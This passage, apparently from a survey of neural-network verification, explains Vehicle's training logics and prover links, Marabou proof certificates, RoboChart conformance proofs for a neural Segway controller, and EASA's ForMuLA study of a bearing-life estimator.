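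Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a talk, sets out one such logic, in which 0 means true and 1 means false. If statement A has penalty a and statement B has penalty b, then

penalty(A and B) = a + b − ab

"A or B" has penalty ab, and "not A" has penalty 1 − a. If both statements are fully true, the penalty for "A and B" is 0, and if either is fully false, it is 1, as in ordinary logic. Partial penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 combine to 0.6. The car's output condition is an "and" of two inequalities, so reducing the violation of either one reduces the total, and the training algorithm can follow the slope downwards. Vehicle uses the limits on the readings to choose sample inputs instead of turning them into penalties, because "for every x" covers infinitely many readings and training can try only some of them.

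Vehicle offers five of these logics, and none is clearly the best. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out that Gödel logic handles "for every" correctly, unlike several alternatives, but is poorly suited to gradient-based training. It scores an "and" by its worse half, so improving the other half doesn't change the score. With any of the five, a low penalty on samples doesn't guarantee that the property holds everywhere, so Marabou still has to check the finished network.

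### The same text as a lemma in Agda

For the theorem prover, Vehicle writes an Agda file that contains the specification, declares the network as a function without a definition, and states the lemma that the network is safe. In place of a proof, the file has a call to Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's result in a stored record. Running Marabou again each time would be too slow, since people working in Agda recheck their proofs several times a minute. The record includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if somebody retrains the network after verification.

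With this lemma, Agda completes the argument about the car for any number of time steps. Daggitt and colleagues believe they were the first to use both kinds of prover in a modular proof of a complete program containing a neural network.

By 2026, Vehicle could export to three more theorem provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues prove the car safe in all four provers and add a harder example, a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the patient's blood concentration of the drug, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

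After a single dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The researchers assume that the device always waits at least as long as a dose takes to peak before giving the next one. Whatever is already in the blood can then only decline, so it is enough for the network to satisfy

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit

The concentration stays at or below this sum until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and covers every moment in time, unlike the car's proof, which covers discrete time steps. Marabou verified the property for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The researchers had trained this network through Vehicle, which they had not done with the car's network, so of the two examples, only the drug device used one specification for training, checking and proof.

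The requirement only prevents overdoses, so a network that always returned a dose of zero would pass. The researchers built their network to show that the specification can be met, and they don't report whether its doses would cure patients. The pharmacological model is also simple, representing the body as a single volume of blood. The Rocq proof holds for any positive absorption and elimination rates that differ from each other, but Marabou checks the network for one pair of rates at a time.

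Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario. A real car must also reach its destination and avoid obstacles, and they suggest designing such systems so that the safety-critical part stays provable while the network optimises the rest. The toy car doesn't need a neural network at all, because the formula "previous reading minus twice the current one" meets the requirement by making the predicted position exactly zero. The example is a good test of the connections between the tools, but it provides little evidence about tasks that do need a network. Vehicle needs a specification to start from, and its developers accept that this makes it hard to apply to language or vision.

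### CAISAR and verifiers that disagree

CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, adds the unit conversion to the network as extra operations, so that the enlarged network accepts feet and radians directly. Vehicle instead rewrites the question in the network's numbers. CAISAR uses this approach to connect one specification language to nine verification tools (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*). It also lets users state properties of several networks at once, but it doesn't connect to a theorem prover for proofs about the surrounding system, and it doesn't train networks.

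Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR bridges the embedding gap, while the Vehicle paper says it does not. Both are partly right, because CAISAR lets engineers write in their own units as long as the conversion is simple arithmetic, but it does not handle the system lemma or its connection to the network.

The extra operations also slow the verifiers down. Alberti and colleagues used the verifier PyRAT to check the ten aircraft properties, each on one network. It proved six when the properties were expressed in the network's own numbers but only two when they were expressed in real-world units, and ran out of time on the rest.

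More worryingly, Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 when they were stated in real-world units, although none should exist. It also reported one for property 10 in the network's own units, even though Marabou itself had proved the property in those units. Alberti and colleagues suspect a mismatch in numerical precision. An Agda proof that relies on such a verdict can be wrong if the verifier is wrong, even if Agda checks everything else.

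### Checking the verifier's work

Marabou and competing verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, so proving them correct is nearly impossible. Komendantskaya therefore recommends proof certificates like the ones Marabou can record. Developers of general-purpose solvers adopted such certificates earlier.

When a property fails, the counterexample is the certificate, and anyone can run the network on it. When a property holds, each branch of Marabou's certificate ends in a contradiction based on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. It states that if such constraints have no solution, one can multiply each by a suitable number and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. The formula that steers the car perfectly gives a small example. In the network's numbers it becomes

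16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ = 4

The first query requires 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. Adding −1 times the equation to this inequality cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1.25, which is false. The certificate consists only of the multipliers 1 and −1, and checking it takes one addition, however long the search for them took.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to Marabou. In the paper's evaluation, the checker rejected 77 of the contradictions because their multipliers were wrong, although the verdicts were correct. The checker was an ordinary C++ program that rounded its numbers, so the same doubts applied to it on a smaller scale. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and has a core proved correct in the theorem prover Imandra. Cordeiro and colleagues note that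 the replacement is slower.

Komendantskaya calls the larger goal proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code: programs that combine ordinary code with a neural network and come with proofs of all three lemmas. The name extends "proof-carrying code", an almost three-decade-old term for programs that come with evidence of their own safety. Some of the pieces are newer than Vehicle. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, which would work with any solver and remove the need to trust it. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside the theorem prover Lean and uses Lean to check certificates from outside solvers, although how much Lean itself proves depends on the kind of property.

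Vehicle does not yet combine these pieces. In the 2026 paper, its developers still ask users to trust both Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. They argue that the compiler is a small risk because Vehicle's language is much simpler than a theorem prover's. They also argue that moving everything into the theorem prover would be impractical, partly because PyTorch, a standard training library, has 3,500 operations, while earlier attempts to verify networks inside theorem provers supported three. They expect to add certificates later.

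### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even a perfect certificate would leave a mismatch between the exact real numbers in the proof and the rounded, floating-point numbers in the running network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs on which a network running in floating point violates a property proved for it over the real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding.

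Specifying the rounding would not be easy either. In floating point, a + (b + c) can differ from (a + b) + c, and the ONNX format doesn't record the order of the additions. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Networks that use only integers avoid some of these problems, but they need different verification methods. Daggitt and colleagues call the question open.

For the car, a margin would probably be enough. If Marabou proved that the predicted position stays within 1.2 metres of the centre instead of 1.25, the argument would still hold with an error of up to 0.05 in the network's output. Someone would still have to prove that the total rounding error on the actual hardware never exceeds that. This should be easy for a network with three layers and two inputs, and much harder for a large one.

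## A self-balancing robot with a neural controller in its software model

Vehicle passes a specification between tools, but someone still has to write it. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, instead takes the specification from a controller that already works. The paper extends RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, so that a neural network can be one of the blocks. The researchers replace one controller of a self-balancing Segway robot with a trained network and prove that the network's output stays within a fixed distance of the old controller's.

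### Diagrams with an exact meaning

The outermost block of a RoboChart diagram is a module, which contains a robotic platform and one or more controllers that run in parallel. The platform lists what the hardware can sense and do, and state machines define each ordinary controller's behavior. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes the core of the language as a subset of UML's state machine notation with a formal semantics. Unlike a UML diagram, every RoboChart diagram has an exact meaning in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), which Tony Hoare introduced in 1978.

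CSP is a process algebra, a calculus of communicating processes. It has operators for building large processes out of small ones and laws for proving what the result can do. A process performs events, and most events send or receive a value on a named channel. With shortened channel names, the controller for the Segway's tilt looks like this:

Angle = tilt?a → rate?b → out!(P·a + D·b) → Angle

The question mark means "receive" and the exclamation mark means "send". The process receives a tilt and the rate at which the tilt is changing, sends a weighted sum of the two, and starts again. Two processes in parallel must perform the events on their shared channels together, so neither can send a value on those channels until the other is ready to receive it. Another operator hides internal events from the outside.

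Proofs in CSP mostly show that one process refines another. Process Q refines process P if Q does only what P can do and refuses an event only where P can refuse it. The second condition matters for robots because a controller that freezes meets the first, since it never sends a wrong value, but doesn't refine a controller that always responds.

### The Segway and its new controller

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) describes a robot with two wheels, a sensor unit that measures tilt, and a speed sensor on each wheel. In its software, three small controllers calculate corrections for tilt, speed and rotation. The tilt controller runs in every cycle and the other two run less often. The software adds up the corrections to set the motors, but subtracts the rotation correction for the left wheel so that the two wheels can turn differently. If the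 robot has tilted too far to recover, the software stops both motors.

The network replaces only the tilt controller, which is named AnglePID in the model after proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard method that responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate of change. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, the first paper on the method, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock note that this controller has no integral part despite its name; it calculates only P·a + D·b.

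In the original software, the main state machine called this formula as an operation. Attala first moved the formula into a separate controller that runs in parallel and exchanges events with the rest of the software, and states that the two versions refine each other. Replacing the formula with the neural controller then changes only one block in the diagram.

The new block holds a very small network, with one ReLU in its hidden layer and one at its output:

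h = max(0, 1.22838a + 0.132874b + 0.125424)

output = max(0, 0.744636h − 0.107753)

### What the metamodel gains

RoboChart's metamodel previously defined a controller only through state machines. The extension adds a second kind of controller, which contains a neural network. Its attributes are the layer sizes, the weights and constants, the activation function, and the events that carry inputs and outputs. Each event has a number so that the tools can identify which one is the first input. The 2025 version also stores the ranges that the tools use to rescale the inputs and outputs. Engineers can type the weights into the diagram or link to a file in a format such as ONNX.

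Well-formedness rules then reject models that fit the metamodel but make no sense. For example, RoboTool, the RoboChart editor, reports an error if

- a node receives two inputs but has three weights,
- the model contains neither weights nor a file with weights,
- a range has a maximum that is not above its minimum, or
- a connection delivers data to an event that should send it.

These checks cover shape, direction and type. If an engineer swaps the indices of the tilt and its rate, the model still passes because both are real numbers. Only the later comparison with the old controller would expose that mistake.

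### Nodes and layers as processes

RoboTool translates the network into Circus, a language that combines CSP with a notation for data. Each connection into a node becomes a process that receives a value, multiplies it by the connection's weight and sends the result to another process, the collator. The collator sums these results, adds the node's constant, applies the ReLU and sends the output to the next layer. The processes in a node run in parallel, as do the nodes in a layer and the layers in the network. A separate process rescales the network's inputs and outputs.

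If both rescaled inputs are 0.5, the Segway's network goes through these events:

| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| First input arrives | 0.5 |
| Second input arrives | 0.5 |
| First connection multiplies by 1.22838 | 0.614 |
| Second connection multiplies by 0.132874 | 0.066 |
| Hidden node adds both and its constant | 0.806 |
| Next connection multiplies by 0.744636 | 0.600 |
| Output node adds its constant | 0.492 |

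The model hides every event except the first two and the last, so the network looks from the outside like any other controller that takes two values and returns one.

This is a laborious way to describe two multiplications followed by a third, but it gives the network the same kind of semantics as the state machines around it, so one proof can cover both. In the Vehicle project, by contrast, people write the model of the surrounding system directly in a theorem prover.

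Attala tested the translation in two ways. FDR, a program that explores all the states of a CSP model, confirmed that a simplified network and the old controller refine each other. FDR can't handle real numbers, so this network had weights of 1 and constants of 0. Attala also wrote the real network in Java, C++ and Python and ran all three versions on 30,000 inputs. Their outputs never differed by more than about a millionth.

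### Conformance to the old controller

A trained network almost never reproduces a formula exactly, so it can't refine the old controller in the strict sense. Attala and colleagues therefore define a looser relation. Let C be the old controller, N the network and ε a tolerance. Approx(ε, C) is a process that behaves like C except that each output value may be off by up to ε. Then

N conforms to C within ε if N refines Approx(ε, C).

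The tolerance applies only to values on the chosen output channels. The network must still accept the same inputs as C, respond when C would, and send nothing extra.

A first theorem removes the processes from the problem. It covers controllers that take all their inputs, then send all their outputs, and remember nothing from one cycle to the next. For these, N conforms to C if

|N(a, b) − C(a, b)| ≤ ε for all inputs a and b,

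where N includes the rescaling. This is an ordinary input-output property. A full PID controller would fail the "no memory" condition, because its integral part adds up past errors, unless some other component kept that sum and supplied it as an input.

A second theorem turns the property into questions for Marabou. It requires inputs with fixed limits and a controller whose output never falls when an input rises. The engineer divides the range of each input into intervals, which cuts the square of possible inputs into small cells. Within one cell, C is lowest at the corner where both inputs are lowest and highest at the opposite corner. Marabou searches each cell for an input at which

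N ≥ C(lowest corner) + ε + δ  or  N ≤ C(highest corner) − ε − δ.

If no such input exists, N is within ε + δ of C throughout the cell. If Marabou finds one, developers can add it to the training data and retrain the network. The bound includes the small number δ because Marabou can't express strict inequalities.

The 2023 paper had the two corners reversed. A network can pass that version even if its error exceeds ε by as much as C changes across a cell. The 2025 version prevents this but requires narrower cells for the same ε.

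For the Segway, Attala and colleagues divided each input's range into 100 intervals, giving 10,000 cells, and set δ to one millionth. Marabou established conformance with ε = 0.085, which is 8.5% of the 0-to-1 range of values.

The grid is probably unnecessary here. The old formula is linear, and Marabou accepts linear constraints that mix inputs and outputs, as in the queries about the car in the crosswind. Two queries over the whole range could compare N with P·a + D·b directly, without adding the width of a cell to the error. The grid is useful when the old controller is nonlinear.

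### From the controller to the robot

Conformance also preserves properties of the complete software. The York researchers used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that, when P is the only non-zero constant, the original program sets both motors to P times the tilt whenever the tilt is small enough to recover from. The version with the network therefore does the same, within a tolerance.

This is a property of the software in its context, which most neural network verifiers can't express. But it doesn't show that the Segway stays upright. The model contains no gravity, wheels or floor, and Attala and colleagues don't derive the figure of 0.085 from the robot's motion. An error of 8.5% that is always in the same direction could matter much more than one that changes direction between cycles. The aircraft networks also reproduced their table closely, but their closed loop still allowed near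 collisions.

The tolerance also accumulates with each replacement. If the first network is within 0.085 of the original controller and a second is within 0.085 of the first, the second may be as much as 0.17 from the original. Attala accepts this limit and notes that the relation isn't suited to comparing one network with another.

### Automatic and manual steps

RoboTool automatically checks the well-formedness rules, generates the Circus model and writes it in a form that Isabelle accepts. In the 2025 toolchain, people still translate that text by hand into the logical predicates used in the theorems, though an automatic translation is in progress. They also choose which controller to replace, separate it from the rest of the software if necessary, and set the tolerance and the number of intervals.

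Marabou answers its queries automatically, but Isabelle doesn't yet check the answers. Attala and colleagues propose to import Marabou's certificates into Isabelle using two general-purpose solvers. Until this is done, the final result depends on Marabou's answers being correct, as in Vehicle.

### Simulink and Isabelle

Other engineers have replaced controllers with networks in Simulink, MathWorks's diagram tool for designing control systems. Raman and Jeppu (2019), in *An Approach for Formal Verification of Machine Learning based Complex Systems*, applied formal verification to machine learning in an aircraft's pitch control at Honeywell. With Gupta, they later proposed a framework in which a network replaces a Simulink controller and a commercial add-on, Simulink Design Verifier, proves properties of the whole diagram. Attala and colleagues acknowledge the framework's advantages, including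 automation and a C code generator, but object that it gives networks no formal semantics and doesn't define in general when a network is an acceptable replacement.

MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* also uses an existing specification for the aircraft networks. Its workflow first checks that the networks reproduce the lookup tables they replace, then checks system requirements with the networks inside a Simulink model.

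Isabelle can also represent a network itself. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2025) define feed-forward networks in Isabelle in two ways: as graphs of neurons, as in textbooks, and as lists of layers, as in the machine learning library TensorFlow. They prove that the two definitions agree wherever both apply. A new command imports trained networks from TensorFlow's JavaScript version, and Isabelle then checks proofs about them, so far for small examples such as a network that classifies lines on a grid. Attala suggests using this work in place of Marabou so that the inputs would not have to be divided into intervals.

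Scale is likely to be a limitation, as with other attempts to verify networks inside theorem provers. Daggitt warns that a network's size alone may crash the prover. Small changes between versions of the prover can also break proofs. In November 2025 part of Brucker and Stell's work stopped passing its checks. In the mailing-list message *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, Brucker (2025) traced the fault to one stored number, which one version of Isabelle read as 0.007082077209 and the next as 0.007082077. In a sense, that part worked as Brucker had intended, as an early warning of such changes.

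Researchers are starting to formalise training in Isabelle as well. The University of Edinburgh's *IsaGrad paper presented at LogicNN FLOC 2026* (2026) describes work in progress on verified automatic differentiation, which training programs use to calculate which way to adjust each weight.

### What the network adds

The Segway's specification is unusually complete. It defines the correct output for every input, within a tolerance, so a useless network can't satisfy it the way a drug device can satisfy its specification by never giving a dose. This completeness is possible because a trusted controller already exists, which raises the question of why anyone would replace it.

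For the Segway there is no good reason. The old controller needs two multiplications and one addition, and the network needs three multiplications, three additions and two comparisons with zero. It doesn't even behave very differently. For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden ReLU is always active, so the whole network reduces to

output = max(0, 0.915a + 0.099b − 0.014)

Except in a small region near zero, this is a weighted sum of the tilt and its rate, like the formula it replaces. Attala deliberately chose a simple case to show how a network fits into a larger model, and the example does show this. It gives little evidence of how well the method works for a network that does something a short formula can't.

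Attala and colleagues argue that networks can save time and memory. This is a fair reply when the old controller uses a lot of either, as the aircraft table did. A network proven to stay close to that table would have been useful. The first theorem would apply here, but the second may not, because a table's scores might not rise steadily with each input.

They also mention that networks adapt well to new data. Conformance can keep a learning system from drifting, but it also limits this adaptation because it doesn't distinguish improvements from faults. If further training improves the network but moves its output more than ε from the old controller's, the network no longer conforms, and retraining it on Marabou's counterexamples pulls it back towards the old controller.

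A looser specification might avoid this problem. RoboChart controllers may be nondeterministic, so an engineer could specify one that allows any correction within a safe band and let the network learn the best correction. The definition of conformance permits this, because the network needs to be close to only one of the allowed outputs. But the first theorem can't be used if the band is wider than 2ε, because its condition requires the network to be within ε of every allowed output. The method would need a new theorem for such cases.

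Work outside York already uses specifications of this kind. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) starts from an abstract model of highway driving that provably never leads to a collision and relates a neural controller to it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to verify stability and safety directly. For a Segway, stability would mean returning to upright after a push, which is closer to what its rider needs than agreement with an older formula. Both approaches leave the network free to differ from any earlier controller, but they require a model of the physical world.

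### Control and recognition

Attala and colleagues limit the comparison to networks used for control. A network that recognises pedestrians has no older, trusted program to conform to, so Attala suggests that a future method might rule out certain behaviours instead of limiting the error.

Other RoboChart users model recognition with probabilities. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light and relies on learned perception. The model leaves out the network's weights and represents the perception system by the probabilities of its outcomes. RoboTool translates the diagram for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events such as a hazard. The result can be exact for the model, but its accuracy for the real robot depends on the input probabilities, which have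 to come from data.

A third option is to put a simpler component between the decision-maker and the motors. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a RoboChart model of a robot that inspects nuclear sites. A safety wrapper intercepts each movement command and forwards or blocks it depending on the current radiation hazard. Engineers can check the wrapper's rules in FDR without knowing how the navigator produced the command, so a neural network could replace the navigator. The wrapper still needs information about the hazard, which is easy to get from a radiation sensor but much harder to get when the hazard is a person who can be detected only by camera.

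## An aircraft-part life estimator and the requirements of certification

Attala and colleagues could compare the Segway's network with an older controller. A network that predicts when a worn bearing will fail has no such reference, because nobody has an exact formula for this. But engineers do know a few properties that any sensible prediction must have. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), a study of whether proofs of such properties could help to certify neural networks.

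### How a network breaks the chain of evidence

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Developers who follow it write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and measure how much of the code the tests run. For example, if a warning light must come on when the oil is hotter than 120 °C, a reviewer can find the line of code that makes the comparison and the tests at 119 and 121 °C. The reviewer can also spot code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

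Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained network's weights can't be traced to individual requirements, because people can't interpret each weight. Test coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage. In ordinary software, code that never runs during testing suggests a missing test or requirement, but coverage gives no such sign for a network. Cofer, a Collins engineer, asks in the 2023 talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* how developers can then show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

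### Three requirements for a bearing

The ForMuLA network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. With a reliable estimate, an airline could replace a part when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals. The input is a window of sensor measurements taken at successive times. The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters along the data. Collins entered three versions of the network in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives their sizes as 5,500 to 28,000 neurons.

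Write x for a window of readings, x′ for a changed version of it, and f for the network's estimate. The simplest requirement is stability. Sensors are noisy, so small changes in the readings should not upset the maintenance schedule:

If every changed reading satisfies xᵢ − δ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δ, then f(x) − ε ≤ f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε.

Here δ is the largest change in a reading, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. In the competition, δ ranges from 5% to 40%, and between 2 and 16 readings change at once.

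Monotonicity comes from the fact that worn bearings don't heal. If higher readings mean more wear, then worse readings must never lengthen the estimate:

If x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every reading, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

The competition also has "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. For example, the estimator should not predict a long life for a badly worn bearing.

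In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) thank Eric DeWind and David Larsen for supplying the bearing data and for feedback on the estimator and its properties.

### From all windows to the test set

Stability and monotonicity each compare two runs of the same network, one on x and one on x′, and should hold for every possible x. Both properties are hard to check. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's specification format couldn't express a property comparing two runs of one network until 2026.

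Kirov and colleagues therefore check the properties only around the points of the test data set. Once x is fixed, f(x) is a known number, so each property becomes an ordinary precondition on x′ and postcondition on f(x′). Both are linear, so existing verifiers accept them. Abstract interpretation first calculates a range that is certain to contain every output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If the range is too wide to decide, simulation searches for an actual violation. If it finds none, the result is inconclusive.

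This makes verification practical but weakens the result, because a proof around each test point doesn't cover the space between the points. Kirov and colleagues call the chosen points representative, but leave it to future work to gather evidence for this and calculate how much the approximation could miss.

### A monotonicity check with numbers

A made-up estimator with two vibration readings, an earlier one (a) and the latest one (b), is enough to show how such a check works:

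f(a, b) = 200 − 50b − 100 · max(0, b − a)

The estimated life in hours falls as the latest reading rises, and falls further if vibration is increasing. For a = 1.0 and b = 1.2, the estimate is 200 − 60 − 20 = 120 hours.

Now let each reading rise by up to 10%. The verifier looks for a violation:

1.0 ≤ a′ ≤ 1.1,  1.2 ≤ b′ ≤ 1.32,  f(a′, b′) > 120

A tester might try the worst readings, 1.1 and 1.32, and get 200 − 66 − 22 = 112 hours, which is consistent with the property. But if only the earlier reading rises, to 1.1, the estimate is 200 − 60 − 10 = 130 hours. The estimated life has increased by ten hours even though the bearing vibrated more, so the property is false.

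It isn't obvious that the network is wrong, though. With a higher earlier reading, the vibration has been growing more slowly, and perhaps the bearing really will last longer. An engineer who accepts this could require instead that the estimate never grows when both readings rise by the same fraction s. Then b′ − a′ = 0.2(1 + s), which is always positive, so

f = 200 − 60(1 + s) − 20(1 + s) = 200 − 80(1 + s)

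This is at most 120 for every s ≥ 0, which proves the revised property. The correct version of the property depends on what "worse wear" means for a series of readings, and only someone who knows bearings can decide that.

Published work also uses the word "monotonicity" in more than one way. A footnote by Kirov and colleagues applies it to the sequence of one indicator's values within a window. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), which studies a turbine engine, examines how the bounds on the estimated life change over time.

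Stability requires a similar decision about ε. If each reading in the made-up example can be wrong by 5% in either direction, the estimate ranges from 106 to 134 hours, so the network is stable if ε is 15 hours but not if it is 10. The maintenance schedule should determine ε, since there is no mathematical reason to prefer either value.

### Proofs and counterexamples

EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence of a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

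The bearing networks are no longer difficult to verify. In the 2026 competition, seven verifiers answered all 62 questions about them within the time limit, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Among the other tools, CORA proved all 45 true properties but found no counterexamples, while SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one property. The published results don't show how many of the 17 refuted properties concerned stability and how many concerned monotonicity.

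These counts are also a poor measure of the estimator's quality. A script picks the test points at random, and allowing larger changes to the inputs makes a property more likely to fail. In 2022 the best tool proved 16 properties and refuted 45. Some counterexamples may also be physically impossible, because a verifier can change 16 readings by up to 40% in a combination that no real bearing would produce.

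Training alone often doesn't produce monotonicity, as the diabetes predictions of Giunchiglia and colleagues showed. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers refuted all 50 monotonicity queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. An alternative is to build monotonicity into the design. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes an engine-life estimator that is monotone, under stated conditions, because it calculates damage as a running sum. The paper uses no solver and makes no claim about certification.

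### Requirements when no formula exists

Many of the networks that aviation companies want to use take images as input. For these networks, regulators ask for suitable data, measured performance and a description of the operating conditions.

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. It acts as a precondition for the whole development, since the developers must show that the network performs well only inside the domain. The aircraft therefore needs a way to detect when it has left. For a network with a few sensor inputs, the domain can be a list of minimum and maximum values, which a verifier can use directly. Cofer calls such a domain simple and says that domains for images are not. A camera's domain might include "daylight" and "light rain", which no one can translate exactly into pixel values.

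Cofer uses the domain to separate three kinds of unintended behaviour:

- poor generalisation, on inputs inside the domain but between the training points
- instability, when small disturbances around a training point cause large changes in the output
- poor robustness, on inputs near the boundary of the domain

The domain also determines the data requirements. EASA expects developers to show that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the intended domain, with no critical gaps. Some researchers write such requirements in modelling languages. Completeness is hard to judge because people must know which conditions matter before they can notice that one is missing.

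For performance, EASA expects developers to choose measures such as average error, test the network on independent data, and give a quantified bound on how much worse it could do on new inputs. If a network makes no errors in 3,000 independent tests, its error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without an error. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble the inputs the network will receive in service, which is again a claim about the domain.

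### What the guidance says about proof

EASA's approach is to write general guidance before approving applications. Its concept papers add a second cycle of data management, training and checking to the usual development process. The papers are not binding rules, and EASA applies them through special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

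| Document | Status | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Published guidance, applied case by case | Not required; under study as acceptable evidence |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Joint industry standard; in draft in 2023 | Not required in the 2023 outline; one way to provide evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, for road vehicles | Recommended for high-risk systems |

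The joint standard matters most for aviation in the long run. Cofer's talk uses its earlier name, AS6983. In the 2023 outline, developers define the domain and the data, train the network, show that it generalises and is stable and robust, and then implement it with traditional methods. Cofer mentions formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing as ways to justify the absence of unintended behaviour.

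ISO/IEC (2023) defines properties and criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, so it partly overlaps with ForMuLA. The recommendations in the last two rows come from *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues of neural network controllers for particle accelerators. The review also describes a workflow from these standards, in which a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a formal methods expert encodes it. The three often misunderstand each other and have to repeat the process several times.

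The US Federal Aviation Administration has worked from individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network and its domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The risk is low because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

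### Partial properties as assurance

Stability and monotonicity proofs give certification a link it otherwise lacks between a requirement that a reviewer can read and evidence about every input in a stated region. The requirement can be traced only to the network as a whole, because no proof explains what a single weight is for. Verification can still expose unintended behaviour. Collins engineers used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network and proved that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. They also found that it sometimes fails to turn away from an oncoming one.

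For networks with few inputs, Collins has gone beyond checks around test points. In a method presented in a MathWorks video, engineers divide the whole input space into regions and use a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a limit in each. If every proof succeeds, the network is accurate to within that limit for all inputs in the space. However, the method needs a known function to measure the error against, and no such function exists for a bearing's remaining life.

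An estimator can be stable and monotone but still dangerous. Adding 500 hours to every estimate would leave both properties unchanged, because they concern only differences between estimates, but airlines would then leave failing bearings in service. An if-then property with a tight enough range could catch the error, but someone would have to know the right range. *Benchmark*, a companion paper (Kirov and Rollini, 2024), fittingly calls stability and monotonicity "non-functional requirements". Proofs about the network also can't help when a bearing is failing in a way that its sensors don't pick up.

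The applications with proofs have also needed only modest assurance so far. According to the 2026 paper on engine life, authorities let operators rely on ground-based health monitoring only for tasks that don't affect safety, and the rules for assuring the analysis software are "still being written". EASA initially excludes machine learning from components at aviation's two highest assurance levels, A and B. But Cofer argues that a network with a simple domain could qualify even for level A if it goes through a full development process and its developers can justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour.

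That seems plausible for a network with a few sensor inputs and a known function to approximate. For the bearing estimator, the proofs can rule out some erratic behaviour, but showing that its estimates are accurate still requires data from bearings run to failure.

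## Image classifiers and robustness to small changes

Engineers could at least require that the bearing estimator never predict a longer life when wear increases, but nobody has a comparable rule for what makes a photograph show a cat. Bollig points out that researchers can still formalise other desirable properties of an image classifier. The usual choice is similar to the estimator's stability requirement, and states that a small change to an image should not change the network's answer.

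### Distance and radius

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each label. The label with the highest score is its answer. Let x be a particular image, c the network's answer for it, and fⱼ(x) the score for label j. The network is locally robust at x within a radius ε if, for every image x′,

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i  implies  f_c(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every label j other than c.

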